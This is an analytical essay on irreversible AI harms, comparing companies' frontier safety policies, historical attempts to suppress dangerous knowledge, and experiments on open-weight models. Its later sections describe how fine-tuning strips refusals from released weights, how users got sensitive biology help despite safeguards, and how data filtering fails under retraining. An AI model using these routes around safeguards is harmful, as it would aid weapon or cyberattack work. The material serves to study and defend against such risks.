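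OpenAI covers persuasion in another document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework includes "harmful manipulation" and names election interference as an example. It also sets a far lower threshold, covering risks that include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI considers many manipulation risks easier to address by monitoring after release than by testing before it. In effect, it relies on correcting harm after the fact, which works only while it hosts the model.

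Neither company includes gradual concentration of power among the three areas it tracks. Suppose a government used AI to replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse its orders, a few offices at a time. If the result were entrenched, it would count as irremediable by definition, but it could still fail the other criteria. Governments have seized power without AI for thousands of years, so the company would have to show that AI made it possible on a new scale or at a new cost. OpenAI would need a test of a model's contribution, and Meta would need a scenario it could simulate. A count of deaths and dollars would also leave out lost political freedom. The irremediability criterion may be hard to apply as well, because it applies "once realized" and a slow takeover may have no identifiable moment when that happens.

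Companies may be able to overcome these difficulties. OpenAI calls the consequences of self-improvement hard to predict and "potentially irremediable", but tracks it by measuring earlier signs. One sign of the Critical level is a model making a generation of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company might find similar early signs for concentrated power, such as a model's readiness to help an official evade a court order. That would measure willingness more than ability, but Meta already tests for some such tendencies when it assesses loss of control.

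### Size at other companies, and scales in place of thresholds

Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe the scope of their policies by the size of the harm. Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February, calling it a voluntary framework for mitigating "catastrophic risks". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and includes a safety roadmap and published risk reports with external review. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses "severe risks". It identifies "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

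A harm can be "catastrophic" or "severe" without being permanent. The difference may be small for weapons, since an attack that kills thousands is both severe and irreversible. It matters more for harms that have only one of these properties. A policy based on size alone could cover a huge but temporary blackout, as OpenAI's and Meta's criteria do, but would not necessarily cover a smaller harm that lasted for generations.

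Academic frameworks, such as Verbruggen's three variables and the 2022 human rights assurance framework, treat reversibility as a matter of degree. Under either, a "partially remediable" harm would get an intermediate grade instead of possibly falling outside the policy. Under the human rights framework, the two-day payment failure would get a low grade for most people and a higher one for a small shop that went bankrupt. Companies that ask only whether a remedy is feasible may overlook these differences.

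A company needs a threshold because it must decide whether to release a model, and the scales don't provide one. An assessor could agree that death is the least remediable harm and still not know what probability of it should stop a release. A company could combine the two methods by grading permanence first and then requiring stronger safeguards for more permanent harms.

Meta's rules for biological weapons show that a developer can classify a harm as catastrophic without requiring near-perfect safeguards. In Meta's example of acceptable results, a model refuses or safely answers at least 80% of a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around the safeguards. Meta may set a higher bar for more capable models and also requires other evidence, and one unsafe answer is far from enough to produce a working weapon. Still, these figures fit a policy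 of reducing the risk much better than one of removing the ability, which Nagaraj and Lee's theorem would require for irreversible harm.

### From criteria to conduct

A company's published policy is good evidence of its stated views and how it sorts risks, but weak evidence that the sorting is right, because the company chose the criteria itself and benefits from a shorter list of risks, which means less testing and fewer delays. The policy also does not prove that the company follows it. At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company's policy for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

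Companies can also rewrite their policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. For models at its most dangerous level, Meta replaced the 2025 instruction "stop development" with the 2026 heading "develop with mitigations", though both versions let development continue once Meta has adequate safeguards. The 2026 version also applies to more models, because a model now reaches that level if further development could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe scenario. In 2025, it had to make the scenario possible in a way that nothing else did.

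The clearest test so far came in 2026, when OpenAI found signs that its Astra model might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's policy requires it to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security, but much of it remained paused. OpenAI also disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

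On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and said that the model required stronger safeguards. OpenAI was therefore still applying the 2025 criteria, although it had announced in August that it would revise the policy. This suggests that the policy has some influence on expensive decisions, but a security incident also prompted the slowdown, and this account of the company's actions is its own.

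One clause says OpenAI may relax its requirements for a kind of risk if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level for that risk without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is that safeguards on one model achieve less when people can get the same help elsewhere. A provider can still repair or withdraw a hosted model, and OpenAI could then restore the stricter requirements, but if the weights are public, the case for weaker requirements may last as long as copies exist.

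## Historical cases: attempts to suppress dangerous knowledge after publication

Governments, companies and scientists tried to withdraw dangerous information long before frontier models could be downloaded. In the best-known cases, they failed once many people had copies. But surviving copies did not always lead to harm, and restraint worked better before publication than after.

### Nuclear designs

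In early 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin with a circulation of about 40,000, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. The editors sent drafts to reviewers, and one reached a professor, who passed it to the Department of Energy.

The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design even when a private citizen works it out independently. A federal court barred publication on March 9, 1979. Judge Warren extended the ban on March 28 in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), basing the decision on whether the harm could be reversed. People can overthrow a dictator or repeal a bad law, Warren wrote, but "only when human life is at stake are such corrections impossible."

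Warren accepted that the ban would seriously infringe the freedom of the press. He also doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and resourceful scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches and get the bomb sooner, so wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. Warren called the difference between this risk and the risk of wrongly banning the article a "disparity of risk".

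The court could control the article. According to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a news report from the time, Judge Warren ordered the magazine to account for every copy. But other people could find the same information elsewhere. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government had declassified it by mistake. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to identify published sources for the design. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts that the Department of Energy classified their letter and seven newspapers then printed it.

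The physicists also complained that the government's lawsuit gave information away. Anyone could have guessed at a design, but by suing, officials had in effect confirmed that Morland's was substantially correct.

In late August Charles Hansen, a programmer who collected nuclear information as a hobby, sent another senator a letter containing his own hydrogen bomb design and gave copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on September 16. The Justice Department abandoned its case the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The ban on Morland's article had lasted six months and cost the magazine $150,000 in legal fees. The article came out that November. Nobody has publicly traced a later weapons programme to it, although a government that had used the article would have no reason to say so.

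In March 2006, at the urging of Republicans in Congress, the Bush administration began posting on a public website some of the documents from 48,000 boxes it had captured in Iraq. Broad (2006), in *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site*, reported that nuclear weapons experts thought roughly a dozen of the posted documents amounted to a basic guide to building an atom bomb.

Officials could delete files from their own site without a court order, but they took weeks to do it. The site began posting nuclear documents in September. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory complained in October, and officials removed two papers, but the complaint never got past middle managers. The other papers stayed up until *The New York Times* asked about them and the government closed the site on November 2, by which time anyone could have saved a copy.

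Sources disagree about how much the documents would have helped a bomb-maker. According to Cornwell's *US shuts down 'how to build a nuclear bomb' website* (2006), the International Atomic Energy Agency protested privately that the documents could speed up Iran's suspected weapons programme. An intelligence official quoted by Cornwell compared them to a road map, which is useful only to someone with a car. The Federation of American Scientists was more sceptical still in *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, since the basics of bomb construction had been public for decades.

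The same commentary describes an earlier withdrawal. In January 2002, after a newspaper reported that the government was selling declassified papers on biological weapons production, officials removed many thousands of documents from public access. The Federation thought this was probably prudent, but officials then kept widening their controls over unclassified information, and the Federation expected the Iraqi episode to make them more secretive again. If so, even a failed recall can do harm by making officials less willing to publish information afterwards.

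### Digital files

US export law treated strong encryption software as a munition until 1996. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for scrambling email so that only the intended recipient can read it, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting a munition without a licence. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed source code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

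Prosecutors closed the investigation in early 1996 without bringing charges, and the government dropped most of the remaining export controls in 2000. No copies of PGP had gone out of circulation. But the controls did affect companies, which had more to lose than hobbyists, and for much of the 1990s American software makers sold deliberately weakened encryption abroad. People disagree about whether the spread of PGP did harm. The police lost access to some messages, but banks and shops came to rely on the same methods. The weakened encryption certainly did some harm. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported it, so an attacker could force a visitor's browser to use encryption that was easy to break.

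By April 2007, hobbyists had found an encryption key, a 16-byte number that let people copy high-definition film discs. That month, the film industry's trade association and the body that licensed the discs' copy protection began sending legal letters to websites that published the number. They relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans tools for getting around copy protection. When the news-sharing site Digg deleted posts containing the number, its users posted it faster than the staff could remove it, and on May 1 Digg stopped trying. An artist, John Marcotte, encoded most of the number in the colours of a striped flag.

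The licensing body also changed the keys on new discs so that the published number would not unlock them. This did not protect discs already on sale, and within weeks hobbyists had extracted the replacement key. The harm was commercial and hard to separate from film companies' losses to other kinds of piracy.

The printable gun files of 2013 are the closest of these cases to an open-weight release, because a machine can turn the file into something that works. Defense Distributed, a Texas nonprofit run by Cody Wilson, posted designs for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded them 100,000 times within two days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*. On May 8 the State Department asked Defense Distributed to remove the files, on the theory that posting them where foreigners could download them amounted to exporting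 arms.

Wilson complied the next day. In an interview with Popular Science (2013), he said the number of downloads proved he had already won. *Blueprints for 3D handgun take refuge in Pirate Bay* (Macpherson, 2013) reported that by May 10 the designs were on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. The site's operators said that in almost ten years they had never removed a file because of outside pressure, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Three years later, *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (Davis, 2016), a federal appeals court ruling, noted that all of the published files were still available on such sites.

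The files spread much faster than the law responded. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Defense Distributed in court, points out that the State Department took nearly two years to rule on whether the files needed a licence, and did so only after Defense Distributed sued. In 2016 the appeals court refused to let Defense Distributed resume posting while the case continued, partly because anything posted in the meantime would stay online even if the nonprofit eventually lost. The government could therefore delay new designs but had no power over those already posted. Whether such computer code is protected speech is still an open legal question, and in September 2026 the US Supreme Court told New Jersey's attorney general to respond in a case about it (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

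Harm followed years later. In 20 American cities, police recovered 32 printed guns at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to figures collected by Everytown, a gun-control group, and reported by WUFT (2025). In New Zealand, police seized two printed guns in 2022 and 87 in 2025, according to RNZ (2026). Those 87 were only 1.3% of the 6,760 firearms police seized that year. A researcher interviewed by SBS had counted 392 reported incidents in Australia since 2013, most of them after 2020. SBS also reports that the man accused of killing Brian Thompson, the head of UnitedHealthcare, allegedly used a printed gun.

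These figures don't measure the effect of the 2013 files. The Liberator fired one shot at a time, and hobbyists have since designed better guns for cheaper and better printers. Police may also have become better at recognising printed parts. But the delay still matters, because someone who assessed the release in 2014 would have found almost no harm and might have concluded that the government had overreacted. American states are now trying to regulate what people do with the files, and *3D Printed Weapons Keep Showing Up in Crime* lists California, Colorado, New York and Washington among those moving forward with new laws.

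### Life sciences

In its brief in the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists warned that genetic engineering might one day produce means of destruction that nobody ought to publish. Biologists faced that problem in 2011, after two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which the wild virus did not do. Ferrets catch flu in much the same way as people.

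According to Scientific American, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out the mutations that made the virus spread. The board had never given such advice before and had no power to enforce it. The information had not reached the public, but it had already left the two laboratories, because Fouchier had described the work at a conference and the journals had sent the manuscripts to reviewers. Officials also failed to find a practical way to give the details only to scientists with a good reason to have them.

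In March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts, the board reversed its advice. It supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. It did so partly because it had changed its view of the danger. Fouchier had clarified, for instance, that ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air did not die of it. The reversal therefore doesn't prove that secrecy is impossible in modern science, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Both papers were in print by the end of June, about half a year after the board's original recommendation, and nobody has linked them to any attack or accident.

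In 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. They injected mice with the bacterial strain and each of the seven available antitoxins, but none worked, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*. The scientists published two papers on the toxin but withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal waived its rule that authors must deposit such data in a public database. The journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed. Science News' *Details of new botulinum toxin withheld* compared the decision to withhold the sequence with the H5N1 dispute.

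The toxin was less dangerous than it had seemed. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received the strain after a two-year wait, and its scientists found that the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile neutralised the toxin, according to GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, guessed in an interview with CIDRAP that the Californians had used an older, weaker antitoxin. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early results, published the sequence in December 2014, 14 months after the first papers.

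This secret held for as long as necessary, but it delayed research on defences. For *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014), GBH interviewed a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute who wished the information had arrived two and a half years earlier. Andreas Rummel, a botulinum researcher in Hannover, had repeatedly asked for the sequence without success. If the existing antitoxin really had failed, people could have died because of the delay.

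Paul Keim, a former chair of the advisory board, approved of withholding the sequence from the public but not from other laboratories. In a commentary that CIDRAP summarised, he pointed out that scientists eventually had to resequence the strain because the first team had not shared its data. He proposed that laboratories exchange such data under confidentiality agreements, perhaps through a neutral third party, and that the secrecy could expire on a set date.

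### Restraint before publication

In early 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard feared a German atom bomb and asked colleagues in several countries not to publish results about nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its measurements that spring. The other groups then saw little point in withholding theirs.

Scientists were more successful at withholding research in 1940. After two physicists in California published the discovery of a new element made from uranium, British scientists protested, and Gregory Breit, an American physicist, persuaded journal editors to send papers on such subjects to a committee. The committee held back the sensitive ones until after the war. For example, papers on plutonium that a Berkeley group submitted in 1941 appeared in 1946. Authors still got credit, because the journals recorded when each paper had arrived.

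One result the Americans kept secret was that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a discouraging result and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German programme. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred from this that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

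Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can issue a secrecy order, which requires an inventor to keep a patent application secret, if a government agency believes disclosure would harm national security. Inventors can claim compensation for losses the order causes, but they risk prison if they disobey it. In recent years more than 5,000 orders have been in force at once. The system works largely because the office sees most inventions before the public does.

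The table arranges the cases roughly by how many people held the information when someone first tried to restrain it.

| Case | Who held it at that point | How long it then stayed out of public view |
|---|---|---|
| Botulinum sequence, 2013 | One state laboratory and its collaborators | 14 months, until tests had shown that an antitoxin worked |
| Fission papers, 1940 | Authors, editors and a committee | Until after the war, in many cases |
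| H5N1 mutations, 2011 | Two laboratories, journal reviewers and others | About six months, until the board changed its advice |
| Hydrogen bomb design, 1979 | The magazine and its reviewers, plus anyone who found the public sources | Three to six months, until newspapers printed similar material |
| Iraqi nuclear papers, 2006 | Any visitor to the site over several weeks | Unknown, since visitors could have kept copies |
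| Encryption software, 1993; disc key, 2007; gun files, 2013 | Very large numbers of internet users | Not at all |

Besides the number of holders, their attitude toward secrecy and the physical form of the information affected whether suppression worked. The botulinum and fission scientists largely agreed with the restraint, while Morland, Wilson and the users of Digg wanted to defeat secrecy. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to a *Scientific American* article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine cut the disputed passages and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed. This was a true recall, possible because the copies were on paper and had not yet reached readers.

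The weakness of early restraint is that people have to judge the danger before they know much about it. In both life-science cases they seem to have overestimated it, but they were able to correct that mistake by publishing later. If they had published first and the toxin had proved as dangerous as it looked, they could not have taken the sequence back. Arrow and Fisher described the same asymmetry for the valley and the dam, and it favours a temporary hold with a planned review over permanent secrecy.

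### The missing successes

A list of famous cases exaggerates how often suppression fails, because cases become famous when it fails. Suppose officials try to suppress 100 items and succeed with 80. If 15 of the 20 failures and only two of the successes become public, a historian will find 17 cases and calculate a failure rate of 88%, although the true rate is 20%.

Nobody knows how often suppression succeeds. The number of patent secrecy orders shows that quiet suppression is common, but not how much of it matters. Some of those inventions may be useless, and engineers abroad may have developed others independently. Keeping an invention secret is also not much of a success if nobody tried to discover it.

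The bias is less serious for files that thousands of people have downloaded. To recall such a file, a government would have to find and delete copies on private computers in many countries, and someone would almost certainly notice. The gun files and the disc key are therefore reasonable evidence that mass recall rarely works, even though the cases as a group cannot show how often secrecy succeeds in general.

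Harm can also stay hidden. Police count guns, but a weapons programme that benefited from the Iraqi papers would keep that secret. In the H5N1 case, the absence of known harm is stronger evidence that none occurred, because an outbreak of the altered virus would probably have attracted attention.

### Published facts and working weapons

Even when suppression fails, people who have the information may be unable to use it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known version of this argument in a 1995 article on nuclear weapons. They contrast explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, with the tacit knowledge that documents leave out. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, uses their distinction to examine where countries that want a bomb find people able to build one.

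MacKenzie and Spinardi draw some of their evidence from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atom bomb. Its physicists expected the hard part to be making the plutonium or enriched uranium. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's summary in The Independent, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

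Later programmes also support the argument. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but did not test a copy until 1949. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos did not test a bomb until 1952. Some of that time went on producing plutonium, so missing skill does not explain the whole delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapon designers, who described judgement that took years to learn from experienced colleagues.

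MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons, their skills would die out with them, and the world could to some extent "uninvent" the bomb. Ritchie (2023) draws on this idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treating the loss of tacit knowledge as one way to make disarmament harder to reverse. On this view, a dangerous capability is easier to recall than the published facts, because it depends on people, institutions and practice that must be maintained.

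One reply is that rebuilding a lost skill is easier than inventing it. Anyone who tried would know that the weapon works and would have far better computers than the first designers had. Published facts also save time, as Judge Warren argued about *The Progressive*. He agreed with Morland's defenders that a design is not enough to make a bomb, and noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. But a published idea could still matter a great deal if it let a sixth country build one several years earlier.

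Tacit knowledge can also spread from person to person without publication. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold other governments equipment and assistance along with designs. This makes MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument less reassuring, though published facts are no more dangerous by themselves. The case suggests that governments should watch experts and suppliers as well as documents.

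A more serious difficulty is that nuclear weapons may be an unusually favourable example. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what a country needs to build one besides the will, including enriched uranium or plutonium, chemists, processing plants, money and a place to test. Withholding any of these can stop a programme even if every fact is public. A printed gun needs hardly any of them. Davis describes how making an untraceable rifle part by hand used to take a drill press, milling patterns and some machining expertise. With the digital files, a computer-controlled mill does most of the machining and replaces much of the tacit knowledge, so someone who has the files is close to having the weapon.

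The argument therefore needs checking separately for each kind of harm. For biological weapons, it depends a good deal on how much laboratory skill people still need once an AI model can answer their questions. Experimenters have begun to measure this.

### What carries over to model weights

Model weights are hard to recall for the same reason the gun files were, which is that people can easily make perfect copies and host them in countries where the original publisher's government has no authority. A takedown letter can be too late even if it arrives within days. The case of the Iraqi papers also shows that a publisher with full control of its own website may be slow to act because warnings are held up inside the organisation. A developer that releases weights and later learns of a danger could have the same problem.

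Released AI models can also be improved out of sight, as printable guns were when hobbyists kept redesigning them after 2013. People who download a model's weights can fine-tune them and share the results, so an assessment made soon after release may miss much of the eventual harm.

Unlike the disc key, a large model's weights can't be memorised or printed in a letter to a newspaper. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, more than 60 billion times as much as the key. A terabyte fits on an inexpensive drive, so size won't stop a determined person from copying the weights, but it makes public copies easier to find. Running the model also takes computing power, and governments can control powerful chips more easily than numbers, somewhat as they control uranium.

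Weights are also harder to rediscover than bomb designs. Morland and Hansen worked out their designs separately from public sources, so the court's order to one magazine could not keep the secret. No one can work out a particular model's weights that way. Secrecy before release should therefore be more effective for weights than it was for the hydrogen bomb, provided that nobody steals them. However, another company can train a model with similar abilities. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind the best hosted ones, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, one developer's restraint delays the spread of an ability by months rather than decades, and the value of that delay depends on how people use it.

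The need for tacit knowledge is a weaker safeguard against a model than against a document. Morland's article could not explain a step that a reader had misunderstood, whereas a model can answer follow-up questions and write working software. A capable model might do nearly all of the skilled work in a cyberattack, which takes place entirely on computers. A biological weapon still requires someone to handle the materials, so the lack of tacit knowledge remains more of an obstacle there.

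The botulinum sequence became safe enough to publish because scientists had tested a defence against the toxin, which suggests that a delay is better used to prepare defences than simply to keep a secret. A developer could similarly hold back the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws until the owners of important systems have used the hosted version to find and fix the flaws in those systems. The weights still could not be recalled after release, and new flaws would keep appearing, but the copies would be less dangerous when they spread. The film companies tried something similar by changing the keys on new discs, but they acted only after the old key was public and could do nothing about the discs people already owned.

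## Experiments: what open models enable and whether safeguards last

Nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them. But a release may still do little harm if the model adds nothing to what people can already do, or if its safeguards survive in every copy. Researchers have tested both possibilities by comparing novices who use AI with novices who have only the internet, and by trying to build models that stay safe when someone retrains them.

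### Biology in the laboratory and on paper

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half had only the internet, while the rest also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They received safety training but no scientific instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

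Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

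Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

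Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because they lacked tacit knowledge that is easier to show than to describe. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a novice would have trouble noticing.

AI made a much larger difference to work that people can do at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did longer tasks on a computer, each using either AI or the internet alone throughout. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63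 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI also beat biologists without it, though the biologists had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

This study is less rigorous than the laboratory trial because it had few participants, and they knew whether they were in the group expected to do better. Yet it may understate how much the models can help, since models working alone often outscored the novices using them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Anthropic's trials had already found that models gave notable help with planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind sometimes had only eight to ten participants.

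The two results are compatible, because one team counted correct answers and the other counted living cells and finished viruses. Someone who knows exactly what to do can still contaminate the dish, so the laboratory figure is the better guide to what a novice could make. Neither study covers trained biologists. They might gain more from a model than novices do, because they could recognise a wrong answer and carry out a right one, or less, because they already know more.

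Both studies used models from around mid-2025, and people can now download better ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It judged the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a hosted model from December 2025. The trials do not show how much such a model would help a novice in the laboratory.

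### Attacks that happen entirely on computers

Testers can have a model attempt an entire cyberattack. In July 2026, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their test results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

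One test used a simulated company network, where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access.

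A second test used 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, in which intruders can run any program they choose on the victim's machine. The best American models managed it for 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. These tests measure what the model can do, not uplift, since a skilled criminal might have succeeded without it.

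Another experiment is relevant to the idea of withholding weights until defenders have repaired their systems. Software makers often publish the code for a repair before the repaired version reaches users, and an attacker can study the change to find the flaw. *Open-weight models*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks such models, summarises an October 2026 test with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The model turned repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Delaying the publication of weights is therefore most useful if users install the repairs during the delay.

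### Why refusals do not last

After a model has learned from an enormous amount of text, most developers train it to refuse dangerous requests. This later training changes how the model responds without removing much of what it knows, so fine-tuning a copy may remove the refusals but leave the knowledge.

OpenAI demonstrated this on gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company made an internal version that refused almost no unsafe requests and was about as capable as the original. Attackers weaken safeguards in this way on purpose, but a company can also do so by accident when it retrains a model on its own harmless documents.

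A lasting safeguard would have to affect the knowledge in the model. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out during training, remove it afterwards, or make it hard to restore.

### Leaving dangerous text out of training

The most encouraging results come from filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). Before training, software searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter discarded any document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main collection. A milder version sent some of these documents to a second program to keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

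The filtered models knew much less about topics related to biological weapons, and on one type of test they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. When they retrained the models on the kind of text they had filtered out, the models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas several hundred steps or fewer could undo earlier defences.

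In absolute terms this is a small amount of training, about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues needed only two specialised chips and 17 hours. They think the main obstacle would be finding suitable text. The research collection they used was deliberately fairly harmless, and producing it and its tests cost more than $200,000. A dangerous collection would probably need scarcer expertise, which would deter an amateur more than a government.

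Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant passage with each question, the filtered models answered well. Another defence, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped. But no defence they tried withstood retraining and supplied passages together. They argue that a person who has already found the passage can read it, so the model adds less. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it is weaker for hundreds of technical papers that a novice could not understand alone.

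These models were small, and the tests used multiple-choice questions. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines' account of its own release, raises the possibility that a more capable model might work out missing facts from what it does know. Partial filtering may also do very little. OpenAI roughly halved several collections of biology text when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

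More recent work tries to filter more precisely. Dangerous sentences often appear in otherwise useful documents, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores removing individual tokens. It also describes a finding from two 2025 studies that a model trained on fewer harmful texts can be harder to teach to refuse correctly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a distinction that would explain this. Helping with a weapon requires precise facts that come from a small share of the training text, but being abusive or going along with a harmful request does not, so filtering does less to prevent those behaviours.

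The method may transfer poorly to models that learn from DNA and protein sequences instead of language. Developers of one such open-weight model, Evo 2, left out data on dangerous pathogens. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes research that found harmful knowledge may remain in such models and that others can recover it with common techniques.

*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that pushes the model away from predicting text on an unwanted subject, in this experiment medicine. With filtering alone, only 100,000 tokens of later training on medical papers were enough for the model to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. With the added training, it took 2.09 million tokens, about 21 times as many but still only 0.01% of the amount of text in the model's original training. In a smaller model, the added training worked even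 without filtering, but it reduced general performance more.

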